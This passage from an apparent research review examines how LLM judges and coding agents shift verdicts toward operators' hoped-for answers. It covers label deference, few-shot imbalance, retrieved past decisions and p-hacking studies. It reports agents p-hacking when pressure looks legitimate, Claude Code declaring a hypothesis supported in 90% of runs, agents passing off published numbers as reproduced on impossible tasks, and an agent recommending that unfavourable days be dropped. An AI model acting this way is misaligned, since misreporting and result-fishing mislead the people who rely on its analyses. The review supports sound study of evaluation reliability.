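Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real cases from a system that checks whether companies' messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older model had got about half of them right. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the older model's 222 errors when it didn't see the older model's label, and 11.3% when it did. For the other 219 cases, which the older model had got right, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label they had chosen. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these cases correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label in 17 of them, or about 10%.

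Some of that deference was reasonable by the Bayesian standard, because GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than the older model. Without any labels, it was right on 215 of the 441 cases, slightly fewer than the older model's 219. But a company that pays for a second verdict wants an independent check on the first. If the judge has seen the earlier label, agreement between the two is weaker evidence, just as a fingerprint match is weaker evidence when the examiner already knows that the suspect has confessed.

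On the compliance cases, warning the judge to disregard earlier results cut the share of correct verdicts that changed to the wrong label from 10% to 4%. The warning did not help on the summarisation task, where GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.46 points with it and 0.43 without it. Asking the model to reason step by step first increased the drop to 0.63.

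## What happens over many classification requests

An operator can send a model many cases in three ways. It can send each case as a separate request with the same system prompt, so the model has no access to earlier cases. It can put many cases into one conversation, where the model can still read its earlier verdicts. Or it can attach examples or past decisions to each request. If the system prompt says which answer the operator hopes for, that hope is present for every case in all three arrangements, but in the first, no verdict can influence another.

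### The same signal in every separate request

Suppose the refund firm now has 10,000 claims, of which 33% deserve rejection, and a hopeful sentence in the system prompt raises the rejection rate by 3 points. That is a modest effect beside the shifts of up to 12 points that single-request experiments have found. The model rejects 3,600 claims instead of 3,300, a net change of 300 verdicts in the direction the firm wanted. The random error in a rate measured on that many claims is much smaller:

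standard error = √(0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.0047, or about half a point

The firm would report that 36% of claims deserved rejection, give or take 0.9 points, and the true figure would lie far outside that margin. With about 250 claims, the standard error would be 3 points, as large as the bias. Adding more claims beyond that mostly makes the firm more confident in a wrong figure. The bias doesn't grow, because the model processes each claim separately with the same sentence in the prompt.

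Running every claim several times doesn't help much either. Averaging reduces the random differences between runs, but every run includes the hopeful sentence, so the average keeps the full 3 points. A majority vote is less predictable. The table shows what happens to two invented claims if the calls are independent.

| Chance of rejection in one call, without and with the hope | Shift in one call | Shift in a majority of 3 | Shift in a majority of 9 |
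|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 13% | +3.0 points | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| 45% and 55% | +10.0 points | +15.0 | +24.3 |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces the bias from an operator's stated hope when the model would nearly always approve the claim, but increases it on a close call. This is because voting amplifies the model's more likely answer, and on a close call the hope has changed which answer that is. In Brown and colleagues' study, for example, the false expert's note overturned correct verdicts even though each verdict was the majority of three runs. Voting among different models can cancel a bias only if the models are biased in different directions, which a firm would have to check first.

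### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

When many cases share a conversation, the model's earlier verdicts might influence its later ones even if nobody expresses a preference. In May 2026, a researcher published a test of this "accumulated message effect". Twelve models answered 63 yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of code was ready for use, an online comment was acceptable or a meal was healthy. They answered each question ten times on its own and ten times after each of several histories, which showed 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with their verdicts. The researcher wrote the histories, using correct verdicts that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split.

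The study concludes that models' answers shift towards the verdicts they have already seen, and that "no" histories have the larger effect. The average score was 11.3 points after a "no" history and 5.3 after a "yes" history. When the researcher compared the two on the same items, the "no" history moved answers about one and a half times as far. The model's most common answer changed in 15.3% of comparisons.

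The size of these shifts is clearer than their direction. The study defines the score after a "no" history as the change in the share of "no" answers. That score averaged minus 11.3 points, which should mean the models said "no" less often, but the main text describes it as a move towards "no". Two other results in the study fit the definition better than the main text's interpretation. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five heated comments every time they were presented alone, but approved all five every time they followed ten mostly negative turns. On the code questions, where the researcher measured the probability of a "yes" directly, both kinds of history raised it in both models tested, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B.

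If the definition is right, the two kinds of history acted alike only in that both made a "yes" more likely. The models moved with a "yes" history and against a "no" history, which isn't conformity. The two models with measured probabilities are small, so their results can't establish the direction for all twelve. The 5-point move towards "yes" after a "yes" history is the only result that counts as conformity under both readings, and it might come from having any history of judgments.

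Some of the findings don't depend on the direction. Items on which a model gave varying answers when it judged them alone had average scores about three times as large as items on which its answer never varied. Fifty earlier turns had no more effect overall than five, although Llama's probability of a "yes" kept climbing as "yes" verdicts accumulated. In two models, five one-sided turns had the same effect at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end or scattered through it. Prompt length alone doesn't explain the effect. When the researcher replaced 50 evenly split judgments with trivia questions, the average score fell from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama.

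In practice, the earlier verdicts would be the model's own. The May study tested this case by having three models judge 21 items in a row, from clearly good to clearly bad. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%, but "no" was the right answer for the last items, so the rise is weak evidence of any influence from earlier answers. Mixing good and bad items removed the rise, but the verdicts then differed from those the models gave in fresh conversations by an average of 11.6 points, compared with 1.5 for the sorted order.

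Yao and colleagues ran a cleaner test with borderline requests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first decided three clear-cut cases in the same conversation, either all approvable or all deniable, and got them all right. It then approved the borderline request 9.4 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials. The 95% interval runs from −26.8 to +5.4, so the true effect may be zero, but the result is no evidence that a run of approvals makes the next approval more likely.

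### Contrast with the cases that came before

A judge may also compare a case with nearby ones, which pushes its verdict in the opposite direction from conformity. For example, an honest claim with a missing receipt looks worse after ten fully documented ones. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, call one version of this threshold priming. They found that people judging how well documents answer a query rate a document higher after seeing poor ones.

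Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, looked for the same effect in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models. They placed documents that human assessors had rated 2 for relevance, on a scale from 0 to 3, after four or eight documents rated either 0 or 3. The model scored the whole batch in one reply. With four documents in each part, GPT-4 scored the documents rated 2 significantly higher after documents rated 0 than after documents rated 3 on nine of ten search topics. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model showed the same contrast in every arrangement. The larger Llama model showed it only in the shortest batches, and in the longest ones the difference was slightly reversed.

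These models are long out of date. Attempts to remove the effect haven't produced a general remedy. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) told three older models to imitate people with particular personalities. A highly agreeable persona reduced the contrast in all eight test arrangements for two Llama 3 models and in none for GPT-3.5. The experiment didn't measure whether the scores became more accurate, so the persona might have reduced the contrast by making the models less responsive to the documents.

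Threshold priming could shift judgments in a long batch away from the operator's preferred answer as easily as toward it. If a refund firm puts the most suspicious claims first, hoping the model will then reject more of the rest, the later claims would look better by contrast.

### When the operator has chosen or confirmed the verdicts

The May study separates its effect from sycophancy because no user in its conversations has an opinion. That is true of the study's own histories, in which verdicts follow one another without comment, but often not of working conversations. Suppose a supervisor at the refund firm reads the first 20 verdicts and writes "good" under the rejections and "are you sure?" under the approvals. The model can now see which of its earlier verdicts pleased the firm, so the distinction no longer holds. It also fails, less obviously, if the firm trims a long conversation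 by deleting mostly approvals, because someone's preference has then determined what the model sees even though nobody has stated an opinion.

Confirming a verdict can also be legitimate feedback. A supervisor who corrects both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections shows the model how the firm interprets its rules, and the model should learn from that. Feedback becomes a preferred-answer signal when it depends on which verdict the model gave rather than whether the verdict was correct. A firm could distinguish the two by comparing the model's later verdicts after a history in which only rejections are confirmed with those after the same history with a neutral "recorded" following every verdict.

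The closest evidence is about challenges to a verdict already given. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that judge models reverse their verdicts when challenged, and that a challenge from an apparent authority is especially effective. The reversals can reduce agreement with human preferences even when the judge reports high confidence. The judge's new explanation often has little in common with its old one, which suggests that the explanation was produced to fit the reversal. A supervisor who asks "are you sure?" about an approval could therefore cause the judge to reverse it. Those experiments don't show whether the question would also make the judge reject the next claim.

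### Examples with a lopsided mix of verdicts

Operators often put a few worked examples in the prompt to show the model what they want. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether the balance of verdicts in those examples affects the judge. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether a model's answer to a question about a video matched the reference answer. It saw four examples, each with a "yes" or "no" verdict. The answers to be judged stayed the same while the balance changed. Two people independently labelled 200 of these answers from each of two datasets, and a language model settled their disagreements.

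| "Yes" verdicts among the four examples | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two (two different sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three "yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human consensus, but with three "no" examples it stayed within two points. On NExT-QA, the three "yes" examples led to 66 wrong acceptances and 7 wrong rejections, while every other set of examples produced an almost even split between the two kinds of error.

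The error counts also show the judge's threshold separately from its ability to tell good answers from bad. On NExT-QA, its sensitivity d′ is 0.84 with three "yes" examples, within the range of 0.43 to 0.93 for the other sets of examples. On MSVD-QA it is 0.71, against 0.56 to 0.95. The judge was poor throughout, and the three "yes" examples made it accept nearly any answer without making it noticeably worse at telling good answers from bad.

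Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards acceptance, so "yes" examples add to the bias while "no" examples only cancel it. The figures don't support this very well, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the human consensus on NExT-QA. The evidence for the asymmetry is also thin. Only one set of examples had three "yes" verdicts, and its mix of question types differed from the others. When the researchers gave one example instead of four, "yes" examples produced acceptance rates 5 to 7 points higher on average than "no" examples, but on NExT-QA one "no" example produced a higher rate than one of the "yes" examples. The model that wrote the answers also saw the example, so these rates include any effect it had on the answers.

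An operator who hopes for approvals could produce this bias just by choosing approvals as examples, but so could an operator with no preference who picks good work to illustrate the task. If the operator drew the examples at random, an uneven mix may be useful information, since it would reflect how common each verdict is. The judge wasn't told how the examples were chosen, so the experiment can't show whether it inferred a preference or copied the most common label.

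### Past decisions on similar cases

A refund firm may also use software that finds similar past claims and shows them to the model with each new one. Yao and colleagues tested this setup on 65 borderline requests under paraphrases of nine real policies. Each request came with three past cases, usually near-copies of it with a few details changed. They varied the facts of the past cases separately from the decisions recorded for them, and kept the new request the same.

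In one case, a customer who had played a computer game for three hours wanted a refund after an update removed its advertised co-operative mode. The policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play. With no past cases to refer to, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in one of six tries. It approved none when given three past cases marked "deny", and all six when the same cases were marked "approve".

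The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate over all 65 requests. Without past cases, the rate was 55.1%.

| Decision recorded on the past cases | Past cases whose facts support approval | Past cases whose facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 41.7 points on average, but the facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the model saw no decisions, approval was 26.2 points lower after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial, much as relevant documents lowered the scores of later documents. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same two effects, at 32.7 and 21.0 points. The effects did not cancel out neatly when the recorded decisions were correct. DeepSeek approved fewer borderline requests after either three rightly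 approved cases or three rightly denied ones than it did with no past cases.

The researchers compared DeepSeek's decisions with the consensus of three human annotators to check whether the push from the facts was a sensible correction, as it might be if approvable past cases reveal what the new request lacks. The push was about as strong on requests the annotators would approve (24.6 points) as on those they would deny (23.3 points), so it often moved the model away from the annotators' consensus.

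Recorded decisions can change a model's judgment even on clear cases, whereas otherwise only close calls are at risk. In a test with invented policies, showing the models past decisions on near-copies of a request moved approval by 28 points in GPT-5.6 Luna and 31 in Claude Haiku 5.5, even on requests that each model had decided the same way both times without past cases. Letting DeepSeek reason before it answered reduced the effect from 55 points to 37.5, but also made it approve far fewer requests to begin with.

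### A hope or a pattern

None of these histories, examples or past cases came with a statement of what the operator wanted, so the experiments can't show a model following a stated preference. Some of them can show whether inferring a preference would explain the results. If a model takes recorded approvals as a sign that the firm likes approving requests, approvals of quite different requests should affect its decisions almost as much as approvals of near-copies. Yao and colleagues tested past cases borrowed from another request under the same policy. Switching the decisions in those cases moved approval by 9.0 points, compared with 42.7 for near-copies in the same run. In a separate run on invented policies, clear cases from the same policy had an effect of 15 to 23 points.

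Most of the effect of a near-copy therefore seems to come from treating like cases alike, which is presumably what a firm that retrieves past decisions wants. The remaining 9 to 23 points could come from the model inferring the operator's preference, but they could equally come from copying a label or from a looser kind of consistency. The contrast effects are harder to explain as deference to the operator, since a model that was trying to match a run of approvals wouldn't become stricter after reading approvable cases.

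For a refund firm, who controls the pattern of labels matters more than why the judge follows it. If the firm chose the labels to encourage rejections, a judge that copies them will produce the rejections the firm wants, even without inferring that preference.

### When shifted verdicts become past decisions

Bias can also build up through stored decisions. When requests are separate, a hope stated in the system prompt adds the same shift to each batch. If the firm saves those verdicts and retrieves them later, the hope can influence new verdicts through both the system prompt and the saved verdicts. When Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the stored decisions at random, DeepSeek's decisions on borderline requests shifted 18 points toward the errors. The shift was 40 points when the errors were in the cases that the search was most likely to retrieve. It fell to 10 points or less when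 a model decided the stored cases again from their facts before DeepSeek saw them.

As a rough calculation, suppose that the hope alone lowers approval of borderline claims by 10 points and that, in such a loop, the system retrieves near-copies of each new claim from those decided in the previous round. Switching all the recorded decisions moves approval by about 42 points, so if the effect is proportional, a 10-point drop in recorded approvals would lower approval in the next round by another 4.2 points. The total drop would grow from 10 points to 14.2, then to 16.0, and level off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.42), or about 17. If the past cases were as dissimilar as the borrowed ones, it would level off at 11.

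Real claims rarely have three near-copies on file, and the experiments didn't follow a record over successive rounds. But if the loop works as assumed, the approval rate would still be about 7 points below its old level in the first round after the hopeful sentence was deleted, because the model would be reading decisions made while the sentence was there.

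## Studies of research in which the user wants a particular finding

A firm that removes the sentence stating its hopes from the system prompt can still get the answer it wants by rewording the prompt until that answer appears. Suppose an analyst at the refund firm believes that one sales region submits more fraudulent claims than the others. She has a model label 10,000 claims as fraudulent or genuine and then compares the regions. If the prompt mentions her theory, the model may lean towards it. But even if the model doesn't, she could try six prompts on three models and report only the one combination that shows a difference. Her report would look the same in both cases, though only the first is a demand effect.

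*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes analysts who lack the skill to find the truth from those who have the skill but let pressure sway their conclusions. When a model does the analysis, the pressure can act on the model, the person using it, or both. Experiments that repeat published research with models as coders or analysts can help show which is happening.

### Trying prompts and models until one delivers

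Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's labels lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. In one, the model classified sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on economics than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on human labels and on the model's labels. They counted the model's result as wrong if it showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference found with the human labels, or got its direction wrong.

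They then gave equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

error risk = ½ × (false positive rate + rate of missed effects + rate of reversed effects)

For GPT-4o, the best of the 18, this comes to ½ × (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%), or about 31%. Models with around a billion parameters reached 50%, close to the 53% that random labels would produce.

None of these errors came from conformity, because the models labelled texts according to coding instructions and were given no hypothesis to support. The errors also didn't particularly favour a researcher who hoped for a finding, since the models missed real effects more often than they produced false ones. But GPT-4o's labels still showed a difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none, compared with 8% for random labels. A model can produce false differences because its errors can fall mainly on one group, whereas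 random errors affect both groups alike and mostly hide differences. For example, a model that tends to read any tweet mentioning Donald Trump as a complaint about content moderation will find more complaints in those tweets whether or not they are there.

A researcher who wants a particular result can exploit these errors by choosing among models and prompts. Each task had only five to seven prompts, many of them paraphrases of one another. With all 18 models available, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Restricting the choice to the seven best models, which a reviewer would probably accept without question, still allowed a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no real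 difference.

These figures sound extraordinary, but repeated trying accounts for a lot. If a test gives a false positive 5% of the time, the chance of at least one in k independent attempts is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

Seven models with five prompts each make 35 combinations, for which the formula gives 83%. The observed figure is lower, at 69.7%, even though the error rate per attempt was higher than the rate used in the formula, presumably because models that label the same texts tend to make the same mistakes. Both figures cover a choice among models as well as prompts, so a researcher who only paraphrased a prompt for a single model would have less room to reach a preferred finding.

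Baumann and colleagues also found that prompt style, meaning whether prompts were detailed or brief and whether they included examples, accounted for less than 1% of what their statistical model could explain about when errors occur. Detailed prompts and prompts with examples carried slightly less risk. Results can still be easy to manipulate, because a particular paraphrase can change a particular result, especially one near the significance threshold, where false positive rates approached 70%.

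The 31% applies to models from the GPT-4o generation, and current ones may well do better. Baumann and colleagues generated many of the hypotheses mechanically, by splitting texts according to whether they contained a keyword, so the rate could differ for hypotheses that researchers care about. Even so, an analyst who can keep trying can still choose among results, though a more accurate model narrows the range. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis for a future model, which the researcher can't try out beforehand.

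Selecting prompts by their results can also introduce a demand effect by accident. An analyst who keeps whichever prompt yields the most fraud findings in the region she suspects may end up with one whose wording hints at the answer, and the hint would favor her finding even if she never noticed it. A line about incentives in an annotation prompt can shift labels, as the bonus for specific answers did with GPT-5.6 Luna.

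### Asking a coding agent for a significant result

A coding agent, a model that writes and runs its own analysis code, can itself p-hack, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (February 2026). According to Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect, under prompts that presented the research in different ways and applied increasing pressure for a significant result.

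Both agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. When the prompt explicitly asked for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented a similar search for significant results as legitimate statistical reporting, the agents systematically tried many versions of the analysis. How far they could inflate a result depended on how many choices the research design left open, such as which control variables to include.

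These agents resisted most firmly when the researcher's hope was plainest, and gave way when the search seemed to have a respectable purpose. A simple wish to please would predict that they give way when the hope is plainest. Their behavior is less like a demand effect than like the obedience of Orne's participants, who tore up their finished sums for hours because they assumed the experiment had a point. A researcher who wants a false result may still get one if the search seems respectable.

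Agents may also favour significant results without being asked to. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) replayed agents' analyses to see what other choices would have produced. It found that agents picked certain options 2 to 12.6 times as often when those options gave the most significant results, although this depended on the model and the context.

### An opinion about immigration and an instruction to confirm

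*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, June 2026) separates a researcher's opinion from an instruction to support it. The study asked Claude Code and Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already answered with the same data. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and their conclusions were related to their prior views on immigration. Each agent completed 20 independent runs, from designing the research to writing the conclusion, without human help.

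Under the neutral prompt, the agents' results were broadly similar to the human teams' results. Most estimates in all three groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, compared with 18 for Codex, and always ran more analyses than it had planned.

The researchers then used a prompt that gave the agents the prior views of an anti-immigration researcher. The agents chose different methods, but their overall estimates and verdicts did not shift. They also did not adopt the choices that had led human researchers with those views to more negative estimates. This prompt is the study's closest equivalent to a preferred-answer signal, since it lets an agent infer which finding would be welcome without telling it to produce one. The lack of a shift is encouraging, but the study covers one hypothesis and one dataset, and 20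 runs per agent could easily be too few to detect a small shift.

A confirmatory prompt, with instructions to select results that supported the hypothesis, sharply changed the conclusions of one of the agents, Claude Code. It declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of its runs, up from 10%, while the distribution of its estimates stayed essentially the same.

A verdict can change this much while the estimates stay the same because it also depends on how the analyst combines dozens of estimates into one conclusion. For example, an analyst might call the hypothesis supported only if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, Claude Code dropped such rules instead of loosening them. About 19% of its estimates under the neutral prompt were negative and significant, or roughly ten in a typical run. Without a rule requiring it to count the other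 estimates, it had plenty of supporting results to select.

Claude Code was following an instruction, so the swing to 90% doesn't measure how it responds when a user only hopes for a finding. Its written verdict is still a false summary of the evidence, and a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell what the prompt asked for. The 73 human teams didn't follow a strict rule for drawing conclusions from their test results either, since the share of results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

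### Reporting the expected number when no analysis is possible

A second June 2026 study used a task with a definite answer. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and code behind 54 published papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and the correct response was to say so.

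With only the data and code, Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex 62.1%, and both recognised every impossible task. When the researchers also gave the agents the original paper, with its published numbers, Claude Code's overall accuracy rose slightly, to 94.5%, but it recognised only 63.3% of the impossible tasks. In the rest, it tended to report the paper's number as if it had reproduced it. Seeing the expected answer led it to do this even though no one had asked it to confirm anything.

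Alizadeh and colleagues also tested a confirmatory prompt that prioritized matching the published results over running the supplied code faithfully. *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports how the prompt affected Codex.

| Codex, in percent | Data and code only | Paper added | Paper and confirmatory prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks answered correctly | 62.1 | 65.4 | 74.1 |
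| Tasks with no usable answer | 17.8 | 12.2 | 0.5 |
| Impossible tasks recognised | 100 | 90 | 60 |

The post compares the 74.1% with the 62.1% that Codex achieved without the paper, a gain of 12 points. The gain is only 8.7 points over the run in which Codex also had the paper, a comparison that better isolates the prompt's effect.

Even the smaller gain may not reflect better work. The benchmark counts an answer as correct if it matches the published result, so an agent that copies the number from the paper gets the same credit as one that computes it. The confirmatory prompt almost eliminated missing answers. Some of the new answers may come from agents persisting longer with broken code, and others may be copies. Only the impossible tasks can reveal copying, because the published number is the wrong answer on those tasks.

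Those tasks hardly affect the average. Recognising six of them instead of nine lowers the score by three tasks out of 221, or 1.4 points, which a modest improvement on the other tasks can offset. Anyone who judged the confirmatory prompt by overall accuracy would adopt it. The evidence of harm is limited, though, because it comes from ten tasks that each agent attempted three times. Codex's fall from 90% to 60% is nine more wrong responses in 30 attempts.

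For the refund firm, a claim whose photograph won't open is the equivalent of an impossible task. If the operator has signaled the expected verdict, a tool-using judge might return it without reporting that it couldn't check the evidence. The firm would detect this only by including some claims that no judge could properly assess.

### Changed facts and changed tone

A report can mislead without misstating any result, for example by describing a weak finding in glowing terms. In an experiment published in September 2026, Balani and Panda scored misstated results and misleading descriptions separately. They gave an unnamed language model a fixed summary of a study's statistics and asked it to explain what the results showed. The four summaries described a real effect, an apparent effect that disappears after accounting for response length, a convincing null result from a large sample, and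 an inconclusive one from a small sample.

Each summary came with one of four requests: a balanced description, complete honesty, harsh criticism that ignored any strengths, or the most persuasive favourable reading. None asked the model to say anything false. Thirty runs of each combination produced 480 reports. A judge model given the correct interpretation assessed whether each report had changed the factual conclusion and whether it had changed the tone. Each cell shows the percentage of reports with a changed conclusion, followed by the percentage with a changed tone.

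| Results described | Balanced | Honest | Critical | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 97 / 100 | 3 / 47 |
| Apparent effect due to length | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 83 | 0 / 13 |
| Null, large sample | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 7 / 100 | 0 / 90 |
| Null, small sample | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 70 / 100 | 100 / 97 |

Balani and Panda conclude that tone changes far more readily than facts and that two combinations account for nearly all the factual changes. Their table supports the first conclusion better than the second. The two combinations, criticism of the real effect and the favourable reading of the small null, account for only 59 of the 88 factual changes. Criticism of the small null accounts for another 21, so the problem is wider than they suggest, and most of the factual changes come from the critical request.

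Most of the reports behind the 100% figure for the favourable request moved away from what the user wanted, although the figure looks like the clearest demand effect in the study. They presented the null result as more conclusive than it was, because a sample that small can't distinguish between no effect and one it was unable to detect. A separate check for overly positive reports found only five among all 480, so the model very rarely turned a null result into a discovery, even when the user asked it to search hard for one.

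The model was much more willing to discredit a real effect. When asked for harsh criticism, it doubted the effect, citing the sample size or overly uniform results. Brown and colleagues' tool-using judges were likewise easier to persuade to fail work than to pass it. The request for criticism was an explicit instruction, however, so a model that lists only weaknesses has done what the user asked. The model errs when it concludes from those weaknesses that the effect isn't real.

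None of the 120 reports on the apparent effect that depended on length contained a factual change. The summary of that effect stated that the result had failed a check, which left little room for interpretation. This fits other experiments, where cues have less influence when the evidence is decisive. But each of the four situations had only one summary, which the model read in every run. Thirty runs show how reliably the model responds to that one summary. A different real effect might have survived the criticism.

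The tone scores are less dependable than the factual ones. A report was supposed to count as a change of tone only if its conclusion stayed correct, but the judge marked nearly every critical report on the real effect as having both a changed tone and an incorrect conclusion. The scores also don't record whether the tone became more positive or more negative. Only five reports in the whole experiment were judged too positive, so it is hard to say what changed in the 90% of favourable reports on the large null that were marked as a change of tone.

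### When the numbers hold

These results are often easier to reconcile by considering where each number came from. An estimate that code calculates from the data does not change merely because the prompt expresses hope for a particular finding. The reported number can change, however, if the analyst chooses to calculate something different or an agent reports a number without calculating anything. The written conclusion can also change with the prompt unless the analyst has fixed a rule for reaching it. This is why Claude Code's estimates on immigration held steady while its verdicts reversed. In the reproduction study, the reported numbers themselves were unreliable because there was nothing to calculate for ten tasks.

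*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's agent for helping staff analyse A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users. The model chooses which procedures to run, but fixed code produces every number it reports. In a number of sessions with staff who wanted positive results, the agent still recommended p-hacking techniques such as leaving out days with unfavourable readings. An analysis done this way could produce a false result even if every figure in it were calculated correctly.

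The same paper notes that time used to limit the search for a wanted result, because an analyst needed hours to try another metric or time window. That now takes seconds, so trying many analyses and having a compliant model reinforce each other. The researcher can keep asking, and the agent can suggest what to try next.

### What happens in ordinary research

Coding agents are now common enough for small biases to matter. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed quantitative social scientists who regularly used one rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. It is still unknown how often these researchers reveal the finding they hope for, and how often the agent then helps to produce it. Daley and colleagues come closest to measuring this, using real sessions from one company, but they report no rate and do not compare these sessions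 with ones in which the user had no preference.

We can't estimate that rate from the experiments. They use deliberately strong requests, and Asher and colleagues chose studies with null results because those leave room for false discoveries. A working researcher is more likely to mention a theory in passing, express disappointment with a table and ask for another version. The agent then learns gradually, over many reasonable requests, what the researcher hopes to find, and no single prompt states it. The null result for the anti-immigration prior gives some reason to expect little effect from one mild statement, but it doesn't show what effect a week of follow-up questions would have.

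The fully automated runs also leave out a researcher who could reject a bad analysis, though that safeguard may be weaker than it sounds. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis work with a coding agent on a policy recommendation. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists, who didn't know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

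That experiment assigned the agent's preferences at random, so it doesn't show an agent picking up a preference from its user. If an agent did pick one up, the researcher might not notice, because she would hear a well-argued case for the analysis she already hoped to run and could easily mistake it for independent advice.

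## Whether models infer the hope or only react to the words

Suppose the refund firm has compared its hopeful sentence with a placebo and found that the hopeful sentence increases rejections. There are three possible explanations. On the word-association account, the word "rejected" made "reject" a more likely answer, regardless of who used it or why. On the inference account, the model inferred that the firm wants rejections and leaned that way, much as it infers what users need in other tasks. On the approval account, the model also inferred what the firm wants, but it conformed in order to win approval, such as a good score.

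A model infers a hope, in the sense used here, if its verdicts follow what the operator wants no matter how the prompt conveys it. It seeks approval if its verdicts also depend on whether the person who holds the hope will see or score them. Neither requires the model to have feelings about the firm.

### What each account predicts

| Change to the prompt | Word association | Inference | Approval |
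|---|---|---|---|
| The firm only implies its hope: "Payouts at this level will close our department" | Little change, since no word names a verdict | More rejections | More rejections |
| The hope belongs to a third party: "A rival firm hopes we will reject most of these claims" | As many extra rejections as when the firm hopes for them | Few or none | Few or none, unless the rival scores the verdicts |
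| The hope runs against the tone: warm praise for loyal customers, then regret that the firm can't afford more refunds | More approvals | More rejections | More rejections |
| Nobody who holds the hope will see or score the verdicts | Same shift as before | Same shift as before | Smaller shift or none |

The inference and approval accounts differ clearly only in the last row, so an experiment has to change the audience to separate them. No published experiment appears to have tested one judge model with all four changes. Existing studies make one or two of them, mostly with a user's belief instead of an operator's hope, and none tests a hope that conflicts with the prompt's tone. In the closest result, from Guo and colleagues, small models moved away from an option when the prompt said it was not the answer. This is evidence against the simplest form of word association, in which naming an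 answer is enough to make it more likely.

### Who holds the belief and who sees the answer

Shapira and colleagues come closest to testing the third-party prediction. They kept a false claim fixed and changed only its source. The four models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and more often still when it came from a credible expert or reference work. If the models had reacted only to the words of the claim, its source would have made no difference.

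Their test in which the user and a credible source backed different wrong options is stricter, because each pair of prompts named the same two options and changed only who supported which. The models tended to side with the source. Word association doesn't easily explain this, and approval-seeking doesn't fit either, because the model is serving the user, not the source. The models seem to have treated the claims as evidence, which a bare hope for rejections doesn't provide. The user's small advantage over a stranger is the only result that looks like accommodation, and even that may reflect an assumption that people who ask a question know something about it.

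The same study ran the test in the last row of the table. The user's false belief had about the same effect when only a private grader would see the answer. A separate check showed that the models knew who would see the answer and used that information when it mattered, so they hadn't overlooked the instruction.

This result is evidence against the model wanting the user's approval, but weaker evidence against it wanting a high score. Whoever the audience was, the model was told in the prompt that its score would depend only on factual correctness, so a model that cared about scores had no reason to agree with the user. A model judging refunds usually isn't told this, so it may have to guess whether anyone is scoring it and whether the score rewards correct verdicts or those the operator prefers.

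### Models that recognise the test

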